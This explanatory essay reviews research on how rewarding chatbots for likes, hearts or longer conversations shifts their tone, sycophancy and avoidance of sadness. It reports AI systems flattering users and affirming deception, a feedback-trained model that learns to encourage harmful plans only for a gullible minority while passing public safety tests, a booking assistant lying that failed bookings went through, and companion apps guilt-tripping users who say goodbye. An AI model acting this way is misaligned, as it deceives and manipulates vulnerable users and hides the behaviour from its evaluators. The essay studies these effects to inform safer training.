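A sentiment classifier rated the trained models' tone as more positive, and Han and colleagues noticed more exclamation marks, although the replies were about as long as before. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Of the evidence on training with real readers' approval, this comes closest to showing that such training makes a model's writing more pleasant. Han and colleagues did not measure sadness or anger separately, so the change could have come from more cheer in ordinary replies, with no loss of sadness where a user needed it.

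The 28% rise amounts to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, yet the change in tone affected everyone who talked to the model, including the great majority who never leave a heart.

The rise in "bye" comes from people often adding a heart to end a chat on a friendly note. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The model with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye again and again when a user typed gibberish. Both heart-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

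Hearts predicted return visits, at least among new users. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of first-day replies that got a heart went with 8% higher odds that the person was still active in the second week. The same rise for thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds. But people who already like a chatbot are likely both to leave hearts and to come back, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people return.

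### People prefer a chatbot that agrees with them

Experiments suggest that people prefer flattery, so it may not be just a quirk of OpenAI's and Meta's training. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a study by Braden Hall and William Hart, published in October 2026, in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One affirmed the person's views, another challenged them, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions.

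People liked the affirming chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking more fully. Rewarding ratings would therefore favour agreement, while rewarding the number of words users type might favour disagreement. The popular model had much the same effect on people as the affirming chatbot. Lee attributes this to training on answers that people like, although the experiment did not test where the model's manner came from.

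*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

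This risk differs from the one on social media. A model that takes the user's side in every quarrel may never insult that user or use angry words. It would become provocative if it attacked a sister or colleague the user had quarreled with more harshly than the user's account justified. A classifier for insults could catch such an attack, but only if researchers tested the model with messages from angry users.

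People can feel heard without being agreed with. *Designed to Agree* describes an experiment in which a chatbot paraphrased people's political views and asked questions about them. People who talked to it became less extreme and less hostile towards those who disagreed with them. Lee also mentions a simulation at Georgia Tech in which replies that endorsed delusions fell by 73.8% when the chatbot was told not to simply agree. Developers can evidently reduce excessive agreement, but if users rate the more challenging chatbot lower, further training on ratings would tend to bring the agreement back.

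### Manipulation aimed at a few users

A chatbot may treat some users very differently from others, which makes the effects of training on ratings hard to detect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, an 8-billion-parameter model talked to the users, who gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model to make approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely before the next round.

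In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rewarded it for supporting them. The model gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging them. In a setting about politics, it learned to agree with users' opinions, however extreme. In a third setting, it learned to lie that failed bookings had gone through, because users gave it bad ratings when it reported an error.

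Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so Williams and colleagues also tried mixed populations, in which most users rewarded good advice and a minority, described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded support for their harmful plans. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. It did this even when it was not told that these users were gullible.

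The other 98% of users offer so little protection because training compares an answer only with other answers to the same request, and in a chat the request includes what the user has revealed. In an invented example, a reply tells an angry user that their sister is a monster. Compared with a neutral reply, it raises the reward by 1 for 2% of users and lowers it by 1 for the rest. If it were a public post, its average reward would be 0.96 lower than the neutral version's, and training with β at 0.5 would cut its odds to about 15% of their old value. In private chats, the same training would cut its odds to about 14% of their old value for most users but raise them about sevenfold for the 2%, provided the model could recognise those users.

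Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not reveal the problem, because scores barely changed from the original model's. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data.

Filtering out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. With this filtering, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

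Williams and colleagues simulated their users and picked settings where they expected trouble. Real ratings are also rarer and less consistent than simulated ones. If 2% of users left hearts at the rate Han and colleagues report, a million replies would get only about 20 hearts from that group, which might be too few for a model to learn from. But a popular chatbot writes many millions of replies, and people who depend on it may rate it more often than others do.

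### Chai's reward for continued conversation

Another message from a user is a less clear sign of approval than a high rating, since people also write back to complain or to correct a mistake. The company Chai Research ran an early test of this kind of reward on an app where people chat with characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional heroes. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the system.

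For each message from a user, a language model with 6 billion parameters wrote four possible replies, and a reward model chose the one most likely to keep the conversation going. The reward model was trained on past chats, and in a typical version a reply counted as a success if the user sent at least two more messages. The company had first trained the language model on novels, because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland.

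Over 30 days, the researchers compared three reward models, each with its own group of new users. The table shows the changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| Outcome that the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Requests for a different reply | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
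| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Of the three methods, choosing replies that kept people talking produced the longest conversations but brought back the fewest users. Avoiding replies that people wanted to replace hardly lengthened conversations but raised retention about twice as much. The retention figures have margins of error of around 4.5 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, longer conversations evidently don't always mean more satisfied users.

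Star ratings were a poor target on this app. Of the replies users rated, 84% got the maximum four stars and only 1.6% got one star. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which could be chance, while one that predicted three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%. Most of the information seems to come from the rare low ratings. OpenAI similarly found thumbs-downs useful.

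Conversation length also depends on things other than the writing. When Irvine and colleagues delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter. They did not measure the emotions in the replies, so the experiment can't show whether people stayed for jokes, arguments or sad stories. The models are also very weak by current standards. Choosing among only four drafts limited the effect too, since choosing among 16 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%.

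### Sad goodbyes

A later study of companion apps looked at the point where a conversation would normally end. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six popular apps.

On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation to delay the goodbye. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others implied that being left would hurt them. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a mental health app called Flourish, had no such replies.

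The audit does not show that training on engagement caused these replies. A companion chatbot may beg because it was instructed to play a jealous lover, or because its model was trained on a lot of romantic fiction. Among the five apps with manipulative replies, Chai had the lowest rate of them, although its owner had published a method for rewarding continued conversation.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six messages, and people could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100.

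| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Plea: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
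| Hint of "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |

The plea expresses distress that a goodbye to a chatbot doesn't call for, and it led people to send about four times as many messages as the polite farewell did, so a reward for session length would favour it. Ratings would probably lower its score, because people who read the plea were much more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, although nobody in either experiment rated the message with a thumb or a heart. A companion chatbot could therefore learn to express more sadness if trained on session length and less if trained on ratings.

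Sadness is not the most effective way to keep people talking, though. Suppose that a companion's reference model answers 98% of goodbyes politely, 1% with the plea and 1% with the hint of one more thing to say. If the reward is the logarithm of the average number of extra messages, ideal training gives these proportions:

| Reply | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
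| Polite farewell | 98% | 83.3% | 27.3% | under 0.1% |
| Plea | 1% | 3.4% | 4.6% | under 0.1% |
| Hint of one more thing | 1% | 13.3% | 68.2% | over 99.9% |

The plea becomes more common under moderate training, but under strong training the hint replaces it almost completely. If the reference model never wrote the hint, strong training would make nearly every goodbye a plea. The result therefore depends on which other tricks the model already has. People may also tire of a companion that always has one more thing to say.

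The hint kept people in the conversation by making them curious. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. After the plea, about half of those who wrote back did so politely, and a fifth pushed back. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Across all the manipulative messages, three quarters of the people who wrote back repeated that they were leaving.

The manipulative messages also made people angrier, and angrier people sent more messages and wrote more words, though they did not stay longer. Rewarding a companion chatbot for the number of messages it receives could therefore make it provocative even without an audience. The evidence that anger led people to write more is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the manipulative messages themselves, because people reported their anger after the conversation, and a longer argument may have made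 them angrier.

The participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes, whereas someone who has confided in a companion for months may feel guilty about leaving it. De Freitas and colleagues found that the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes, but they did not test the plea at both durations or study longer relationships. The opportunity to use either tactic also arises only when users say goodbye, which they did in 11.5% to 23.2% of the conversations in three collections that the researchers examined, and more often in long ones.

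One participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's goodbye on Reddit, where people called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive". A reward based on what happens inside the app would not include those comments, but such bad publicity could still restrain a company.

### When the user brings the sadness

Most sadness in chatbot conversations probably comes from the user. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that more than 80% of the companion chats that participants donated to researchers focused on emotional and social support. In these conversations, a model that avoids sadness might try to cheer up someone who wants to talk about a loss.

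Han and colleagues give an example from Meta's chatbot in which a user says their day is going badly. The version trained without hearts offers sympathy and ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The reply with a higher predicted chance of a heart begins with almost the same sympathy, but then adds that "tough times are temporary", offers a list of resources, and doesn't end with a question.

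The second reply is not cheerful, but it moves the user towards comfort and the end of the conversation, which fits the wider drop in follow-up questions. A model can become sad-averse without writing anything cheerful, by giving people fewer chances to say more about what is wrong. Measuring the sadness in its replies would miss much of this change, so researchers would also need to check how often it invites a sad user to continue.

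A reward for continued conversation would push the other way, toward asking what is on the user's mind, because users are likely to answer, and the answer may well be sad. Such questions could help someone who needs to talk. The reward could also teach a companion chatbot to keep returning to a painful subject, because the number of messages doesn't show whether the user found the conversation comforting or just couldn't stop.

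Ratings could have another effect if they reward a model for matching the user's mood, as the GPT-4o update suggests. A grieving user might give a thumbs-up to a reply that shares the grief, and a heart to one that kindly ends the conversation for the night. None of these experiments compared these signals. A comparison would require training three copies of the same model, one each on thumbs-ups, hearts and continued conversation, then giving each copy the same messages from bereaved people. The judges would need to see whole conversations, since a sad reply that helps someone talk and one that keeps them from going to bed may look similar.

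## Models trained to write in a positive tone

Meta's chatbot became more positive when the company rewarded it for receiving hearts, but people can also give a heart because a joke was funny or an answer was correct. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI tested the effect more directly by rewarding a language model for happy writing.

### GPT-2 and happy continuations

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model short passages from books and had it write the next 24 tokens. Paid labellers compared four continuations of each passage and chose the "most positive and happy" one, considering the moods of the characters and the narrator as well as the events. The team trained a reward model on about 5,000 of these choices, then used it to train GPT-2 by reinforcement learning.

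On 1,024 new passages, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. Two labellers who saw the same four continuations agreed on the best one only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices, so the training data was noisy. Training can evidently change a model's tone even when readers don't agree closely about tone.

In one passage, three people who want to help some terrified villagers walk up to a constable at a police station. The original model had someone introduce themselves, ask for an officer or offer help. In all three continuations from the trained model, the constable smiles, and in one his eyes twinkle as he listens. The sentences make sense but don't fit the fear in the scene. This example shows what such a reward can do, but it is only one passage and the labellers had asked for happiness, so it doesn't show what readers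 would choose for themselves.

### What the penalty prevented

The team also trained a smaller GPT-2 with an automatic reward from a classifier that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive. Because they knew this reward exactly, they could estimate the highest possible reward at each distance from the reference model. The reward rose as the model moved further from the reference model, but the text became less natural. After two million continuations, the model's reward was still well below the highest possible for its distance, but longer training closed most of the gap.

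Without the penalty, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The penalty prevented this and also kept the continuations on topic, which was necessary because the labellers judged only style. It did much less to preserve sadness and fear, because a smiling constable is ordinary English and the model could write about one without incurring much of a penalty.

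Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on human choices of happy text, adjusting β during training to keep the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model at about 10. A typical continuation was then about 22,000 times (exp(10)) as probable under the trained model as under the reference model. Best-of-n sampling would need at least 60,000 drafts to diverge that far from the reference model.

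The definition of "positive" also matters. Labellers preferred the model trained on their own choices to one trained with the review classifier in 77% of passages. One likely reason is that a positive review expresses satisfaction, which is different from describing a happy scene. A reader can give five stars to a heartbreaking novel. People can also like a sad text, so rewarding likes need not have the same effect as rewarding happiness.

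### Stories that ended at a wedding

A more extreme case is known only from an anecdote. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a blog post about models that keep returning to the same few answers, relays it from Paul Christiano, one of Ziegler's co-authors. OpenAI had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and every passage the model continued ended up at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

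The post introduces the story as "something like this" and gives no sample texts, counts or training settings. Christiano said the team had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset and that, as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate further. The case is plausible but too poorly documented to show how much training it takes to produce such a model.

The reward formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the reference model breaks off a story to describe a wedding in one of every million continuations. For weddings to become as common as everything else combined, exp(reward gap / β) has to reach a million, so the gap must be about 14 times β. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 across the reference model's texts. On that scale, the gap would have to be 14 standard deviations with β at 1, which is hardly possible, but only 1.4 with β at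 0.1.

The model may have converged on weddings because the reward model gave them a higher probability of being happy than it gave other pleasant events. A reward model trained on likes could also score one topic above the rest, and that topic need not be cheerful.

### Votes for a friendly tone

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) examines whether people favour a positive tone when nobody asks them to, using votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale, with instructions to ignore the user's messages and how pleasant the subject was.

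The analysts then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of winning while holding the others fixed. It allowed for the quality of each model as well as the length, formatting, emojis and tone of the answers. They repeated the analysis without length and formatting, and also calculated simple win rates:

| Tone | Coefficient with length and formatting included | Coefficient without them | Win rate against neutral answers |
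|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | +0.029 | +0.042 | 64% |
| Positive | +0.015 | +0.026 | 59% |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 | – |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 | 36% |
| Very negative | −0.003 | +0.001 | 54% |

A positive tone helps, but part of its apparent benefit comes from length and formatting. Adding them to the regression shrinks the coefficients for both positive tones by at least 30%. The coefficient for length is 0.238, about eight times the one for a very positive tone, but this comparison is rough because LMArena doesn't explain the units.

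Even a modest preference could matter in training. At a win rate of 64%, ideal training would multiply the odds of a very positive answer against a neutral one by about 1.8 when β is 1, and by about 280 when β is 0.1. These figures are probably too high, because the win rates don't adjust for which model wrote the answer or how good it was.

The labels are also a poor measure of sadness, because none of the five describes it. Gemini's instructions define a negative tone as dismissive, critical or frustrated, and a very negative one as angry or sarcastic. LMArena's example of a negative answer corrects the user's wording of a riddle about a girl called Sally, then wrongly concludes that she has seven sisters instead of one. If irritable answers are often wrong, voters may be marking them down for the mistakes rather than the tone.

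Very negative answers beat neutral ones, perhaps because some users ask for harshness. In their analysis, Chen, Chiang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a chatbot to "Roast me". Users might also vote for a sad poem if they had asked for one. If so, training on votes would make ordinary answers friendlier without making the model avoid sadness when users request it.

### Happy endings in model-written stories

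A model has more freedom to write something sad in fiction than in answers to factual questions. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 819 film synopses from Wikipedia. They disguised names that might identify the films, then had GPT-4 write its own synopsis for each film from the genre, title and opening situation. Sixteen people with training in English or story analysis labelled the plot shape in 440 of the human and GPT-4 synopses.

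Plots that decline steadily, or that fall, recover and then fall for a final time, made up 23.9% of the human synopses but only 3.0% of GPT-4's. Plots that rise steadily from misfortune to success made up 13.0% of GPT-4's synopses, compared with 4.4% of the human ones. GPT-4 also placed the major setback and the climax earlier, which left less room for tension.

The researchers then measured the main character's emotions sentence by sentence. They had GPT-4 choose three adjectives for the character's feelings in each sentence, then looked up the adjectives' valence and arousal in a word list. GPT-4's stories were more pleasant and less arousing than the human ones, and both differences grew in the second half of the stories.

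GPT-4 seldom chose an unhappy ending, but when Tian and colleagues asked it for particular plot shapes, it wrote unhappy endings about as reliably as happy ones. On average, it succeeded about 55% of the time with unhappy plots and 54% with happy ones. It produced a steady decline only 33% of the time, but it did no better with the Cinderella plot, which ends in triumph. It succeeded 64% and 67% of the time with the two other plots that end badly.

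Tian and colleagues suggest training on human feedback as one possible reason for the happy endings. They did not compare GPT-4 with a version that lacked this training, so their results can't show whether it is a cause. Their own readers also seem unlikely to have rewarded cheerful endings. One could not choose between two stories because both had very positive endings, "which was annoying to me".

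GPT-4 is now an old model, but a later study found a similar tendency in science fiction. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) mapped the relationships between characters and found that they were more positive in model-written stories than in human-written ones.

### What changes between stages of training

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closer to finding where this tendency begins. They studied OLMo, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developer publishes versions from several stages of training. The base model was trained only to predict text. Later versions were also trained on example answers, then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check.

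Each version continued the same unfinished stories, including 3,023 from *The New Yorker*. A classifier then gave each sentence one main emotion. The approximate shares for the *New Yorker* stories were:

| Emotion | Human authors | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote far more conflict than the human authors, and the final model wrote far less. Sadness stayed fairly stable once the model had learned from example answers, even though it was then trained on preferred and rejected answers. In this case, training on preferences seems to have made the writing calmer without removing much of its sadness.

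Sadness could still have fallen between the base model and the version trained on example answers. Li and colleagues can't attribute a change at that step to training alone, because they gave the base model only the story but gave the later versions instructions as well. The later versions were told to keep the story's tone, so they may have included sadness that they would have left out of their own stories.

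The classifier is another weakness. In a test on literary sentences, it found 72% of the sad ones, but about half the sentences it labelled sad were not sad. It also missed all four examples of grief. The finding that sadness stayed stable is therefore less certain than the finding that conflict fell, which Li and colleagues checked in more detail.

### Reward models and requests for sadness

If a reward model gives sad text lower scores even when the request calls for sadness, training will probably make a language model avoid it. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten publicly available reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One reward model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". Its lowest-scoring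 words included "massacres" and, more strangely, "pathologist".

The reward models gave happy words high scores, as expected for a positive question. They also distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, and this reversed when the question was negative. The scores therefore depended on the request, which is some evidence against a fixed penalty for anything unpleasant. But one-word answers can't show how a reward model would score a sad poem.

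Reward models that prefer model-written text could indirectly favour cheerful text. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of stories in which people preferred the human-written one. The reward models did much worse on these than on pairs of model-written stories, and tended to favour the model-written story. If model-written stories are happier than human-written ones, training a language model with such a reward could make its stories even happier. *StoryAlign* did not test whether happiness affected the scores.

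The clearest test of how reward models handle requests for sadness uses images. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of happy people to make them look sad, angry or afraid, changing as little else as possible. They then gave reward models a description of the negative emotion and checked whether the matching picture scored higher, as it would half the time by chance.

| Model | Sadness | Anger | Fear |
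|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, not trained on preferences | 95% | 96% | 79% |
| HPSv2 | 88% | 70% | 64% |
| ImageReward | 77% | 55% | 49% |
| HPSv3 | 44% | 19% | 32% |

BLIP, which only measures whether a picture matches a description, usually identified the right emotion. The three reward models trained on people's preferences did worse. When the description specified sadness, HPSv3 scored the happy picture above the sad one more than half the time.

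Guo and colleagues also compared the image generator Flux Dev with DanceFlux, a version trained further on a reward for attractive pictures that match their descriptions. They asked both for faces with a particular emotion and used BLIP to score how well the pictures matched the request, from 0 to 1. DanceFlux scored higher than Flux Dev on happy faces (0.61 compared with 0.50) but lower on sad faces (0.36 compared with 0.48) and angry faces (0.27 compared with 0.51). When a description mentioned a negative emotion only once, DanceFlux usually drew a neutral or even happy face.

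This comparison of a single model before and after training is better evidence about the effect of a reward than a comparison of GPT-4 with human authors, but it can't show how a language model would behave. People may want pictures to be pretty without wanting elegies to be cheerful. The part of the reward for matching the description also did not preserve sadness, so a separate score for following instructions may not be enough to preserve it in text.

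### Other causes of cheerful text

Safety training can make a model avoid dark subjects even if readers like them. Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even when its attitude was positive, so their reward for happiness also discouraged such text. This became clear when a coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, and the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text in response to even the most innocent passages.

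Safety rules may also affect harmless words. Christian and colleagues found that reward models gave low scores to terms for some minority groups, and suggest that this could be a side effect of training against harmful text. Such training may lead a reward model to give low scores to words that often appear in abuse. Words such as "suicide" could get low scores for the same reason, which would make a model trained on those scores less likely to write a poem about a friend's death.

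Instructions to be helpful are another possible cause. One of Tian's readers complained that the characters in GPT-4's stories solved their conflicts by "talking it out" or through "community effort". That is sensible advice for a user with a problem, but it makes a tragedy dull. Researchers can easily test this by running the same model with and without the instruction.

The training text may also lean towards happiness. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), a study of stories by GPT-4o mini, argues that a model trained on self-published novels and Hallmark film scripts would probably reproduce their plots. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) cites a 2015 paper by Dodds and colleagues whose title reports a "universal positivity bias" in human language. But OLMo's base model wrote more conflict than human authors, so its training text can't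 explain why the final model was so calm.

Training text can also influence the reward model, since developers usually build one from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares how models from Meta's Llama family and Google's Gemma family respond to a question about the greatest thing ever. Relative to each other, Llama favoured "Freedom" and Gemma favoured "Love". Two developers who start from different language models could therefore train reward models on the same likes and reward somewhat different emotions.

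People can easily blame the wrong stage of training for a model's behavior. *Mysteries of mode collapse* originally attributed the repetitive answers of an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its author discussed this explanation with dozens of people for months before learning that OpenAI had trained the model with a different method.

### Isolating the effect of likes

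To test whether likes make a model avoid sadness, researchers could train two copies of the same reference model. They would reward one copy using a reward model trained on posts with their real likes, and the other using a reward model trained on the same posts with the likes shuffled among them. The second reward model would learn nothing about readers' tastes but would keep any bias from its own training text. Both copies would need the same prompts, instructions and safety training.

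To be comparable, the copies would need to end training at the same distance from the reference model, which using the same β would not guarantee. Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same β could end at quite different distances, so they adjusted β to reach a target. With both copies at the same distance, a consistent difference in sadness would have to come from the likes. A third copy, trained on likes after removing the part that sadness predicts, would help show whether the difference came from readers' response to sadness itself or from something else they liked.

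The test should treat neutral requests, requests for sad writing, and messages from grieving people separately. A chatbot may well be averse to sadness if it turns a requested elegy into a list of happy memories, but not merely because it answers a question about dogs with exclamation marks and emojis. Replies to grieving people are harder to judge because they can be calm, or even hopeful, and still take the loss seriously. For those replies, ratings from bereaved people would be more useful than a count of sad words.

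Averaging over all requests would hide the most important failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are for elegies, and training lowers the elegies' sadness from 3 to 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. The average sadness of all 1,000 answers would fall by only 0.04. Slightly more cheerful openings in the other 980 answers could easily change the average more, even if the elegies stayed as sad as before.
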